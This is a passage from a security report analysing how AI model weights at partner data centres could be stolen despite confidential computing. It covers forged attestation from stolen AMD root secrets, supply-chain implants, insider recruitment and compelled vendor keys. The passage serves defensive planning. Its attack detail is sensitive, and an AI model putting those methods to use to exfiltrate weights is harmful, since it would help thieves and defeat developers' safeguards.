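| A flaw in circuits or permanent code | Voltage faults on AMD Zen 1 to Zen 3 | Stop accepting that model | Honest machines of that model also lose access |

Firmware updates can repair a flaw across a whole product line. On servers from the EPYC 7001 series to the 9004 series, AMD used them to fix a weakness that let an administrator load malicious microcode, the low-level instructions inside the CPU, and so break into CVMs. AMD's newer CVMs report their firmware version during attestation, so a developer can refuse machines that haven't installed the updates.

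This works because AMD ties the attestation key to the firmware version. Versions run from 0 to 255. The chip starts from its root secret and applies a one-way function, H, once for each version below 255:

secret for version v = H applied (255 − v) times to the root secret

Suppose version 10 has a flaw and an attacker steals its secret. Applying H again gives the secrets for versions 9, 8 and so on. The attacker can't go the other way, because H is practically impossible to reverse, so the secret for version 11 stays safe. A developer who insists on version 11 has shut the attacker out. (AMD repeats the procedure for each firmware component.)

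An attacker who has the root secret can apply H to it 244 times to get the key for version 11. Buhren and Krachenfels obtained the root secret of a Zen 3 chip by labeling their own firmware as version 255. No later update could protect that chip, because the attacker could compute the key for every future version.

AMD and the researchers who attacked Milan in 2026 disagree about whether it needs a further repair. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) states that the company fixed the firmware-loading flaw in 2021 and that the attack is impossible on later firmware. AMD also told the researchers that their method of reading the root secret needed no action, because it depends on that flaw. But the chip's permanent startup code doesn't stop anyone from reinstalling the older firmware. AMD's answer is reasonable for attackers who can't reinstall it, but the server's owner can, and can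 then use the stolen secret to forge a report that appears to come from fully updated firmware. A key server therefore has to reject Milan by processor model, because checking the firmware version isn't enough.

Revoking a chip's certificate only stops future forged reports. It can't undo the leak of a model key. An operator with thousands of approved chips can also use a different chip's key for each request, so that no chip attracts enough attention to have its certificate revoked.

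### Would a cloud company attack its own customers?

Many people consider this test unrealistic. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future revenue by attacking its own servers than it could gain. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends cloud companies as hosts for similar reasons, and because their buildings are tightly controlled and often in undisclosed locations. But the recommendation applies only if the host is a neutral party with no incentive to attack either side. A cloud company that trains its own frontier models competes with the developer, so it doesn't clearly meet that condition.

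The argument from reputation also depends on the chance of getting caught. A company that would lose 50 times what the weights are worth to it is deterred only if that chance is above 2%. The chance would easily be that high for most crimes against customers, but this theft is harder to detect because a forged report looks genuine, the company owns the laboratory, and the stolen weights could stay on its own computers. The strongest deterrent is probably the number of employees who would have to keep the secret. Reputation is a weaker deterrent for a small or new operator, which has less business to lose.

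These points concern a decision by the company's management, and a rogue team inside the company is a different attacker. Buhren and Krachenfels name maintenance staff, security staff and system administrators as people who could carry out their attack. Damage to the company's reputation deters them much less, since they would not bear most of the loss. But they have to hide the attack from their colleagues, which limits their window of opportunity. If they had only a few hours with the server, the attack on the CPU key would score 26, the same as for the technician. Staff who examine failed hardware are harder to defend against, because they can keep a GPU for weeks and nobody expects it back in working order.

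An operator may also be pressured from outside, for example by a government that can compel it to cooperate. Its good intentions and fear of losing customers then offer little protection, and it may not be free to warn the developer. Whoever applied the pressure could use the operator's staff, spare chips and laboratory. A developer who accepts the argument from reputation should therefore record which of these three cases it covers. For a large cloud company with no competing models, reputation is good evidence against an attack ordered by management, but weak evidence against one by a rogue team and almost no evidence against one compelled from outside.

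## Testing against implants and altered parts in the supply chain

In this test, someone alters the hardware before the partner installs it or while it is away for repair. The attacker may add a part, known as an implant, or change an original one. The technician and the cloud operator both start with hardware that left the factory as designed.

To steal weights, an implant must reach either plaintext or a useful key and have a way to send what it finds to the attacker. Many alterations meet only one of these requirements. An extra chip on the PCIe connection can read only ciphertext. An altered memory stack would hold plaintext weights, but it connects only to the GPU, so the weights would have to leave through another part. An accomplice at the partner site can make an implant more useful by collecting recordings or controlling the host's software.

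### From chip design to repair

NVIDIA designs its GPUs, but other companies make them. TSMC fabricates the processor dies, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. After packaging, the GPUs go onto boards with voltage regulators and connectors, and a server maker adds CPUs, memory and network cards. *5G Hardware Supply Chain Security Through Physical Measurements* (Booth, Dowell and colleagues, 2022), a report for the US standards agency NIST, finds that hardware is vulnerable at every stage from design to disposal. The report covers phone-network equipment, but much of it applies to chips and circuit boards of any kind.

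| Stage | Possible alteration | Who could make it | Would GPU attestation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Hidden circuit or deliberate weakness | Vendor's engineers; suppliers of design tools and ready-made circuit blocks | No, because every genuine chip has it |
| Fabrication | Circuit added to the layout | Foundry staff | Not if the chip still signs normally |
| Packaging | Altered memory stack; extra circuitry inside the package | Memory maker; packaging staff | Probably not |
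| Board assembly | Added chips, tapped connections, changed voltage regulators | Board factory; parts suppliers | No |
| Server integration | Altered CPU board, network card or management controller | Server maker | No, though some of these parts have their own firmware checks |
| Shipping | Anything a workshop can add to a finished server | Shippers, customs staff, intelligence services | Only fake GPUs or altered GPU firmware |
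| Repair and return | Altered replacement parts; implants added during repair | Repair contractors, parts dealers | Only fake GPUs or altered GPU firmware |

An alteration made early in the supply chain is hard to find, but it is also hard to target at one customer. A foundry engineer who changes a chip's layout affects every customer for that chip, and any of them might notice. Someone who intercepts a crate can identify the customer from the label, but has to work quickly and leave the server looking untouched.

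### What a valid attestation report leaves open

A valid GPU attestation report shows that the die holds a key NVIDIA burned in, runs firmware NVIDIA signed and has the expected settings. A counterfeit GPU has no such key, so it fails attestation. Counterfeiting is the most common problem in the electronics supply chain, and Booth and colleagues cite an estimate that it costs legitimate manufacturers about $100 billion a year. Attestation also catches altered GPU firmware, unless the attacker has stolen NVIDIA's signing key.

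It doesn't show what surrounds the die. An extra chip on the wiring between the CPU and its memory could record memory traffic, as the TEE.fail interposer does. The chip would already be in place when the server arrived, so nobody would have to carry equipment past the guards or shut the server down to install it. The attacker would still need control of the host's software to steer useful data to the chip, so this implant mainly helps a partner's administrator who has no technician to work with.

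Altered power circuitry could replace another piece of laboratory equipment. Buhren and Krachenfels made older AMD processors accept unapproved firmware by briefly lowering their voltage. An attacker could try this remotely with a voltage regulator altered to lower the voltage on command, though it is unknown whether this would work on a current processor. A regulator that reported small changes in power use could also serve as a side channel.

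A genuine chip can also have a tapped connection. This matters most for Hopper's unencrypted NVLink, because an attacker who builds the tap into a board has much more time than a technician to work out how to decode the traffic.

A flaw in the chip's design is harder still to detect, because the chip is genuine, its firmware is unaltered, and the attestation report is accurate. For example, the GPU and the driver use private random numbers to agree on session keys. If the GPU's random number generator secretly produced values that an attacker could predict, the attacker could calculate the session keys from a recording of the key exchange and decrypt the weights as they crossed PCIe. Only the vendor has the design files needed to check for this thoroughly.

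Nertney and Mandakolathur advise developers to assess whether the whole system can be trusted, rather than one device, and note that motherboard vendors can prove the authenticity of parts such as the management controller. That helps with chips that have their own keys, but a connector or simple voltage regulator has no key to sign a report with, so someone has to inspect it.

### What governments have done

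In one well-established case from the early 1980s, the Soviet Union intercepted electric typewriters on their way to the US embassy in Moscow and added parts that recorded and transmitted keystrokes, according to Booth and colleagues. The Soviets could copy every document the staff typed on those typewriters.

The best evidence for interception of computer equipment is *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal article from the US National Security Agency that became public in 2014 through Edward Snowden's leaks. It describes how the agency's staff divert shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, install "beacon implants", repackage the equipment and send it on to the customer. Photographs show a workstation for installing the implant and people carefully opening a package. The article calls such operations some of the most productive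 that the agency's hacking unit carries out.

It also describes one case in detail. The NSA altered equipment bound for the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, the national phone company, which planned to use it in the country's internet backbone. After several months, one of the implants contacted the agency's servers. The agency then discovered that the mobile phone network used the same backbone, and began collecting records of who called whom and from where. The access also let it reach other mobile networks in the region.

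This is strong evidence that a capable state can alter equipment in transit without the customer noticing, at least for months, but weaker evidence about how. The article doesn't say whether the agency added parts or changed firmware, which matters here because attestation can detect changed firmware. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations*, published in May 2014 after press reports linked the practice to its products, notes that the document identifies no Cisco product or implant technique.

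Cisco later shipped equipment to decoy addresses to make it harder to target (Schneier, 2015, *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*). Decoy addresses make it harder for an interceptor to identify the right box, which is useful against an agency that can open only a small share of the world's parcels, but they don't protect the box itself.

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek published the best-known report of implants on server boards, alleging that Chinese operatives had placed tiny chips on Supermicro motherboards that reached companies including Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. Bloomberg published a longer account in 2021, which Supermicro also disputed. Nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. The attack is technically plausible, but the story does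 not establish that it happened.

Public records can't show how common hardware implants are. Booth and colleagues report that specific unclassified examples are hard to find. They cite 13 reports from 2005 to 2018, but these cover both counterfeits and malicious changes. Governments presumably keep most of the cases they know about secret.

### Malicious circuits inside chips

In 2016, a University of Michigan team showed that a malicious circuit can be very small by building a processor with one hidden in the empty space of its layout. The circuit contained a capacitor that collected a little charge each time a nearby wire switched. An attacker's program could switch the wire often enough to fill the capacitor, which then changed a single bit in the processor and gave the program full control. Ordinary programs rarely switched the wire that often, so standard tests would be unlikely to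 trigger the circuit by chance.

The team put its circuit into an open-source processor with a simple design. An attacker trying to steal weights from a GPU would have to find the right place in a vastly larger design, and would still need software on the machine to trigger the circuit. At a partner site, the operator controls a lot of the software. But the firewall that keeps the host out of GPU memory depends on a few circuits, and a hidden change to one of them could let the host in without changing the firmware.

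Detection has lagged behind. One approach is to measure small side effects of a chip's operation, such as its power use or radio emissions, and compare them with those of a normal chip. Booth and colleagues describe a trial in which the US Air Force Research Laboratory tested five such systems, all close to commercial release. The laboratory designed an encryption circuit and five altered versions that these systems ought to be able to detect. It then ran the systems on chips without revealing which version each one was. None of the five systems could tell the versions apart at a statistically significant level.

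That result dates from 2022 or earlier, and the laboratory expected the equipment to improve. It thought the systems' hardware was maturing faster than their calibration and analysis. But the test chip contained a single encryption circuit. An accelerator contains billions of transistors whose activity changes with every workload, so a small addition would be much harder to detect. A developer has no practical way to check an accelerator's die for hidden circuits and has to rely on the vendor and the foundry.

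### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple takes on much of this problem itself in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which runs AI models that are too large for its phones and computers. The threat model in *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's original design description, includes a sophisticated attacker with physical access who might extract data from a running server, whom NVIDIA excludes. Apple tries to make attacks on many servers expensive and easy to discover, and to limit what an attacker gains from compromising a few, but it doesn't claim that its chips would stop every such attack.

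Apple starts with inspection. Before sealing a server, it lists the components and takes high-resolution images of them, then activates a tamper-detection switch. When the server reaches the data center, several Apple teams check it again by comparing data from independent sources, while an outside observer watches. Apple issues a certificate for the server's keys only after these checks, and a user's phone won't send data to a server without one.

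The second part, which Apple calls target diffusion, stops an attacker from steering a chosen person's requests to a compromised server:

1. The phone removes identifying details from the information used to route the request.
2. It attaches a single-use credential, which shows that the request is legitimate without revealing who sent it.
3. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address.
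4. The system that distributes requests offers the phone a small group of servers, without knowing whose phone it is.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.

An attacker who controlled one server would therefore see only a small, random portion of requests. To follow a particular person, the attacker would have to compromise so many servers that Apple would probably notice.

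Target diffusion protects users' data but does little for model weights. Each user's request is different, but every server that runs a given model needs the same weights, so a thief can steal them by compromising any server that holds a full copy. A developer worried about theft can adopt Apple's inspection process but needs another way to limit the damage from a single altered server.

### PCC in 2026

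Apple still runs PCC on its own chips, and Apple (2026) says that a facility in Houston builds and ships its advanced AI servers. An independent auditor examines the process for putting PCC servers into service. Apple publishes an audit report each quarter on the previous 12 months, and the latest one on its July 2026 list covers the period through April 30, 2026. The auditor gives no opinion on Apple's AI services.

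According to Apple's description in that report, members of three separate teams must take part before a server gets its certificate, and each server has to pass five checks. Some PCC servers are in buildings run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, where Apple depends on those companies for physical security. The audit doesn't cover that security, and Apple relies on reviewing the companies' own audit reports each year.

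In 2026 Apple also extended PCC to Google's data centers, which makes it a close parallel to a developer at a partner site. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists NVIDIA GPUs, Intel CPUs with TDX and Google's Titan security chip as the hardware. NVIDIA confirms that the GPUs are Blackwells in confidential mode. Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone, and has added two measures against supply-chain attacks:

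- It keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet. New entries can be added, but nobody can change or delete old ones without leaving evidence.
- For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation has to rest on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors.

InfoQ (2026) reports that an attacker who compromises only one of Intel, NVIDIA or Google can't break the chain of verification. This should help against a forged Intel report like the one TEE.fail produced, because another company's chip would also have to attest to the machine.

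Neither measure would reveal a tap on the board. Two uncompromised chips can both sign accurate reports while an implant sits between them, and a ledger lists the parts that belong in the fleet but doesn't show whether someone has modified them. Apple's announcement doesn't mention component imaging or tamper switches for the Google servers, so it isn't clear that they get the same physical inspection as Apple's own. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer of 2026.

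Careful hardware checks don't prevent software flaws. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), from the security company Sentry, describes a path traversal flaw in PCC's software for which one of the company's researchers received a $150,000 reward. A path traversal lets an attacker reach files outside the folder that a program is supposed to use.

### Accepting a delivery

A developer that buys servers for a partner site can set its own acceptance procedure, but one that rents them has to negotiate with the partner, which owns the hardware and may not want a customer to open it. Apple's arrangement with Google shows that a large customer can at least get an independent record of the parts. The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for supplier checks, physical inspection and tamper detection.

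A reasonable procedure has four steps before a server receives any weights:

1. **Records.** Each supplier signs a list of the chips it ships, with serial numbers and cryptographic identities, and the developer checks the list at every handover. Microsoft does this in a program called Project Odyssey, in which suppliers upload signed lists to a tamper-evident database. Records expose a swapped or missing chip, but not an extra part whose installer never recorded it.
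2. **Sealed transport.** The factory closes each server with numbered seals, photographs them and sends the photographs separately. Cisco lists live tracking of shipments and tamper-resistant packaging among its measures. Ordinary tape isn't enough, since the NSA's staff were evidently able to open and repack boxes without alerting the customer.
3. **Checks on every server.** Inspectors open the server, photograph both sides of each board where they can, and compare the pictures with the parts list and with a reference board. They measure the power circuits and test the connections. They also run attestation on every chip that supports it.
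4. **Closer tests on a sample.** A laboratory takes X-ray images of the boards in a few servers and may take some parts to pieces.

Step 3 needs a reference board that the developer has good reason to trust. If the board factory added an implant to every unit, a reference board from the same factory would have it too, and the boards would match. Comparing boards with the original design files avoids this problem, but the server maker has to agree to share the files.

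The fourth step is necessary because modern circuit boards have many layers, and an inspector can see only the outer ones. Booth and colleagues suggest X-ray tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image from many X-rays. Dissolving or grinding away a chip's layers and photographing each one with an electron microscope gives the highest assurance, but this is slow and expensive, and it destroys the chip. X-rays can also damage parts, which is a reason not to use them on every server.

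Outside laboratories can get these tests wrong. Booth and colleagues cite the US chip industry's trade association, whose members had numerous examples of laboratories misjudging whether a chip was authentic. The standards that laboratories followed in 2022 also concentrated on counterfeit chips and didn't cover circuit boards or complete systems, although one for assemblies was in development. A laboratory that follows them may spend most of its effort on counterfeits, which GPU attestation already detects, and little on board implants, which attestation misses. The developer should specify the tests it wants instead of asking for a standard inspection.

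### How many servers to inspect

Suppose a delivery of N servers contains k altered ones, and the laboratory examines n of them, chosen at random. If its tests never miss an alteration, the chance of finding at least one altered server is:

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that every server in the sample is clean.

Suppose a delivery of 100 servers includes 4 that have been altered, and 25 are chosen at random for testing. The first server chosen is clean with probability 96/100. If it is clean, the second is clean with probability 95/99, and so on. Multiplying all 25 fractions gives a 0.31 probability that the whole sample is clean, so the chance of finding at least one altered server is 69%.

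| Servers inspected out of 100 | 1 altered | 4 altered | 10 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 35% | 67% |
| 25 | 25% | 69% | 95% |
| 50 | 50% | 94% | 99.9% |

Sampling works well against an attacker who alters many servers, such as someone at the board factory, but poorly against one who alters a single server in transit. If one server in 100 has been altered, the laboratory would have to examine 95 servers to have a 95% chance of finding it.

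The main concern for weight theft is a single altered server. A server with eight Rubin GPUs has 2.3 terabytes of HBM, enough for two full copies of the example model, so an attacker with a working implant in one such server might not need to alter another.

Real tests also miss some altered servers. If the laboratory recognizes an altered server only half the time, the chance of finding one in the worked example falls from 69% to about 42%. If only one server is altered, the chance falls from 25% to 12.5%. A moderately good check on all 100 servers can therefore be more useful than an excellent check on 10. With a single altered server, checking all 100 finds it half the time, while checking 10 finds it at most 10% of the time.

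The developer should choose the sample itself, after the supplier has handed over the whole delivery, so that nobody can prepare the servers that the laboratory will test. It can also choose at random which servers to load the weights on. If it picks 10 of the 100 servers this way and its key server accepts only those 10, a single altered server has a 10% chance of being among them. The benefit shrinks as the model runs on more of the site's servers, and disappears when it runs on all of them.

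### Repairs and returns

An inspection shows only the state of a server on the day it is inspected. Servers in a busy data center often need new parts, and a replacement board can introduce an implant long after the original server passed every test on delivery. Apple therefore requires a chain of custody for PCC server hardware throughout its life.

The simplest precaution is to order spare parts with the servers, inspect both together and keep the spares sealed on site. If someone opens a server outside an approved repair, the developer's key server should stop accepting that machine until inspectors recheck it. Each approved repair needs a record of which parts came out, which went in and who was present.

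A server that comes back from an outside workshop deserves more suspicion than a new one, because the workshop knew whose it was and may have had it for weeks. If all its original chips are still there, its identities will match the records and its attestation will succeed even if the workshop tampered with it. The developer can have it inspected like a new delivery, with the closer tests as well, or ask the partner to use it for work that doesn't involve the weights, which is usually cheaper.

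## Testing against a state intelligence service

The attacker in this test is the intelligence service of a capable state, with the 1,000 experts and $1 billion that RAND assumes at SL5. Its laboratory may be no better than a large cloud operator's, but the service can combine recruited staff, altered hardware, unpublished flaws and legal orders in one operation, and can make many of the people involved keep quiet. It can also choose which site to attack.

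### Combined operations

A technician acting alone lacks the encrypted weights, and an implant usually needs help from someone who controls the host's software. An intelligence service can get each missing piece from a different source. It might get the encrypted file from a backup administrator it has recruited, an attestation key from a server it intercepted in transit, and access to the site's network through an unpublished flaw. None of its helpers needs to know about the others, so one arrest exposes only part of the operation. No single organization sees all the signs, since the partner might notice a large copy, the shipper a late delivery, and the developer an unplanned restart.

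Thiergart and colleagues also warn of "composition attacks", in which an attacker extracts data by combining operations that an accelerator permits individually. Current accelerators have nothing to prevent this, and attestation wouldn't reveal it because the developer has approved each piece of software involved.

The choice of site matters because every site that runs a model holds the same weights. Suppose each site has a 5% chance of containing a weakness that the service can exploit, independently of the others. With n sites, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is:

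P = 1 − 0.95^n

That comes to 40% for 10 sites, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50. Real sites are not independent, though. Many use the same servers and software, so a single unpublished flaw could compromise all of them at once.

### A state that attacks from abroad

A foreign service has no legal authority over the partner, and local police can arrest the service's agents, so it depends on secrecy and may prefer countries where it is less likely to get caught. Yusuf Mahmood, a researcher at RAND, told Transformer that weights would be "significantly harder" to secure if US companies built abroad. Another expert said that theft by China would be easier abroad, partly because US agencies are less able to investigate and prevent it. Both were discussing models trained abroad, but a thief would get the same weights from a site that only runs them.

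Recruiting an employee can cost very little. In 2014 and 2015, Saudi Arabia recruited two Twitter employees to get information about its critics. Ali Alzabarah, an engineer, looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts. Twitter suspended him in December 2015, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day, beyond the reach of US prosecutors. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, received a luxury watch and about $300,000, well under the $1 million that RAND allows an SL3 attacker. A San Francisco jury convicted him in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other crimes, and the judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

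A case at Google shows that an insider can go unnoticed for more than a year. In May 2022, a software engineer named Linwei Ding began copying files about the company's AI chips and the systems around them to a personal account, eventually taking more than 1,000. According to the US Justice Department, Ding pasted the material into a notes program on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office to make it look as if Ding was there. Google discovered the copying in December 2023. Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, and a jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, cited the case as a sign of how poorly AI companies were protected, because most of the industry looks to Google as a leader in security.

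Prosecutors said Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but the public record doesn't show that an intelligence service recruited the engineer, so the case is better evidence of what an insider can do than of what a state did. Ding's method wouldn't work for copying a terabyte of weights, but it would easily work for a 32-byte model key.

The usual defense against recruitment is to vet staff. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can do this well enough against an SL5 attacker or needs the government's help. At a partner site, the developer may not know the names of the people who need vetting.

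### A state that hosts the site

The host state can give orders to people whom a foreign service would have to recruit. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and that even the laws of close allies don't always suit US interests. In February 2025, for example, The Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users later that month.

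If a state orders the partner to hand over the weights and the partner has no keys, the state gets only the encrypted file. But if the key management service is in the same country, the state can demand the model key too. The developer should therefore keep that service, and the staff who can edit its policy, outside the state's jurisdiction.

**An order to admit technicians** is more dangerous. The state's specialists could arrive as ordinary contractors and work on the servers for months. With the operator's help, they could use any method available to the operator, including moving a server to a laboratory.

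Seizing the machines is a poor way for a state to steal weights, and sending technicians would work better. Cutting the power erases the HBM, and a developer who learns of the seizure can stop sending keys to those machines. If the state keeps the servers running, it can't install a memory recorder, and its main options are to tap Hopper's NVLink or exploit an unpublished flaw in the TEE.

### The example of Stargate UAE

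Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt computing cluster for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus that the US and the United Arab Emirates announced in May 2025. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). In November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed the site as under construction and named G42 as the likely owner of the chips there.

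The partner and the host state are hard to separate. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. The state may therefore not need a legal order to get the company's cooperation. American operators can keep G42's staff from administering the servers, but a company that builds a site and owns its chips could have many ways to reach the hardware.

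Official statements on access mostly concern who may use the chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) states that American companies will operate the data centers and that the computing power is reserved for large US cloud companies and approved providers. According to The National (2025), US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government would authorize such sites only if they worked with US-approved operators.

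The US relaxed its controls in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets the UAE's government agencies and armed forces receive advanced AI chips without a license. Eight US companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, can also receive them without one, as can G42 and its subsidiary Core42 until April 6, 2027.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that G42 can now host frontier models without the security conditions attached to earlier chip shipments, and that protecting weights may become harder because the US government has less visibility and legal authority. Core42, by contrast, says the change in export status will strengthen AI security, according to Combs (2026) in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*. The Just Security article gives a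 specific mechanism, the loss of conditions that came with licenses, though a developer can write similar conditions into its own contract.

G42 says that it screens staff, restricts physical access and logs activity in the environment where it runs advanced US chips. It also plans a system that continuously shows where those chips are and who is using them. A US official told Congress in February 2026 that the system would let American policymakers check for breaches of export rules, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). If someone outside G42 can verify the locations, the system might reveal that a server has been moved to a laboratory, but it would not reveal a recorder attached to a server that never left its rack.

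None of the Commerce Department's announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* (2025) or the July rule mentions model weights. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The department announced the Diffusion Rule's withdrawal two days before it announced the campus.

Other companies' statements are no clearer. Microsoft (2025) says that it uses GPUs in the UAE to "provide access to" models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, which does not establish whether those models' weights are on the GPUs. Microsoft and G42 have a binding agreement to meet or exceed US standards for cybersecurity and physical security. OpenAI says Stargate UAE could provide computing power to users up to 2,000 miles away. If the site runs OpenAI's models for those users, the models' weights have to be in its GPUs.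 OpenAI has not disclosed which models it will put there or where it will keep the keys.

Iran damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in wartime attacks in March 2026 and later threatened Stargate UAE. The Straits Times reports that officials now expect to spread most of the campus over several locations, with some buildings underground. This would make the project harder to destroy, but if every site held the weights, a thief would have more sites to choose from. The aftermath of a strike would also provide good cover for theft, because many servers would be restarting and repair crews would need access quickly.

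The UAE has strong reasons not to steal weights or let anyone else steal them. Its chip supply depends on US goodwill, and TNW cites a Bloomberg report that G42's executives have discussed selling a majority stake to American companies to secure access after April 2027. There is no public evidence that the UAE has tried to steal a model, but its incentives could change during the life of a data center.

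An agreement between governments could reduce the legal risk. G42 promotes "digital embassies", under which a country's own law would govern its data and systems hosted abroad. If the US and the UAE applied such an agreement to model weights, it could rule out lawful orders to disclose them, but it wouldn't prevent a covert operation.

### Attacks through the chip vendor's keys

An intelligence service that controls a chip vendor's keys can forge the attestation evidence that all the vendor's customers rely on. What it can do depends on which keys it has.

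| What the service controls | What it can do | What could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware-signing key | Make a GPU run altered firmware | The firmware's measurements aren't on the developer's approved list |
| Firmware-signing key and the published reference values | Present altered firmware as an official update | The developer delays updates and checks that other customers received the same version |
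| GPU certificate key | Certify a fake device as a genuine GPU | The developer recorded each GPU's identity key on delivery and accepts no others |
| CPU certificate key | Forge a CVM's report, then borrow a real GPU's report, as in TEE.fail | The developer did the same for each CPU |

The defenses in the last column are inferences from how attestation works. They make a stolen key less useful, because the service would also have to attack a particular chip or fool the developer's staff. They don't protect a developer whose records came from a vendor that was already compromised.

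No one is publicly known to have stolen the keys behind NVIDIA's GPU attestation. But in February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$, whose members included British teenagers, broke into NVIDIA's network and published two of its code-signing certificates. NVIDIA had used these for Windows software, not GPU firmware, and both had expired. Criminals still used them to sign malware, because Windows continued to accept some drivers with old signatures. The theft doesn't show that Lapsus$ could have reached the GPU keys, since vendors normally guard such keys more closely.

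A theft from Microsoft is closer to the kind of attack a developer should fear. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen signing key to forge login credentials for its email service. The forged credentials passed Microsoft's checks, much as a forged attestation report would pass a chipmaker's. The US Cyber Safety Review Board found that the hackers had reached the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. When the board reported in April 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. The State Department discovered the intrusion through unusual activity in its own logs.

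A government could also order a vendor to use its keys. In February 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would remove protections from a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case in March after someone else unlocked the phone, so the courts never settled whether the government could compel Apple to do this.

A US order to NVIDIA is a secondary concern for an American developer, because the same government could send the developer an order too. It matters more for a developer elsewhere, since Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies. Requiring evidence from two vendors, as Apple does for parts of its cloud, helps against a thief who has one vendor's key but less against a government with power over both.

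An intelligence service can even own the vendor. In 1970, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments. The two agencies rigged many of the machines so that they could read the messages. Iran grew suspicious and jailed one of the company's salesmen for nine months in 1992, but the operation continued. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the ownership in February 2020. In November 2020, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993.

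Crypto AG shows that a security vendor can betray government customers for decades. The Soviet Union and China didn't trust the company and never bought its machines. Hiding such a betrayal at NVIDIA would be much harder, because it is a large public company and many outside researchers study its products. But an intelligence service might need only a few recruits with access to NVIDIA's signing system, rather than ownership of the company.

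### Can a commercial TEE help against a state?

One view is that no commercial TEE can resist an intelligence service. Vendors exclude the physical attacks that such a service is best at, and the design depends on keys held by people the service can recruit or compel. The service can also try another site if it fails at one.

The opposing view is that a TEE, even if it can be beaten, removes the easiest attacks and forces the service into riskier ones. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart argued similarly about security measures in general, saying that companies could make attacks "a lot more expensive" even if they started late.

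The table tests these views by comparing what a service would gain from several operations at a site with and without a TEE. It assumes the developer keeps its keys outside the host country.

| Operation | Without a TEE | With a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit a host administrator | Plaintext weights | Encrypted file and metadata |
| Use an unpublished flaw in the hypervisor | Plaintext weights | Encrypted file and metadata |
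| Order the operator to hand over the weights | Plaintext weights | Encrypted file |
| Use an unpublished flaw in the TEE | Not needed | Possibly the weights or the model key |
| Send a technician and an administrator | Not needed | Plausibly the model key on current Intel servers |
| Steal or compel the use of vendor keys | Not needed | The model key, if the developer has no further checks |
| Recruit someone who edits the developer's key policy | The model key | The model key |

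A TEE alone isn't enough to protect the weights from a state intelligence service. Several operations in the table could still succeed, including one that needs only about $1,000 of equipment. But the TEE still helps, because without it a single administrator could copy the weights remotely, and the host state could get them by sending the operator a letter.

A TEE does not always force a state intelligence service into riskier operations. An unpublished flaw in the TEE could let the service work remotely and quietly, as the software-only attack on AMD's older Milan processors showed. The service could also recruit someone on the developer's staff, who would never have to approach the partner site. The TEE also creates a new target, the chip vendor's attestation keys, which are useful to a weight thief mainly because developers rely on them.

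The TEE's value also depends on which state is attacking. A foreign service that has to send people into the building risks arrests and a diplomatic crisis, and may have only one chance. The host state's technicians run little risk of arrest in their own country and can take their time. The main deterrent is the damage to the host state's relations with the developer and the developer's government if the theft is discovered.

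*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and other fields to rank possible improvements to AI security. They ranked confidential computing fourth in importance, but their top choice was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. The study warns that state threats exceed what any company can handle alone.

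A developer that protects its own staff, build systems and key policy at least as well as the partner site can reasonably count a TEE as an obstacle to a foreign service. But it should assume that the host state, with patient and covert effort, could obtain any weights loaded at that site.

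## Comparing the value of the weights with the cost of an attack

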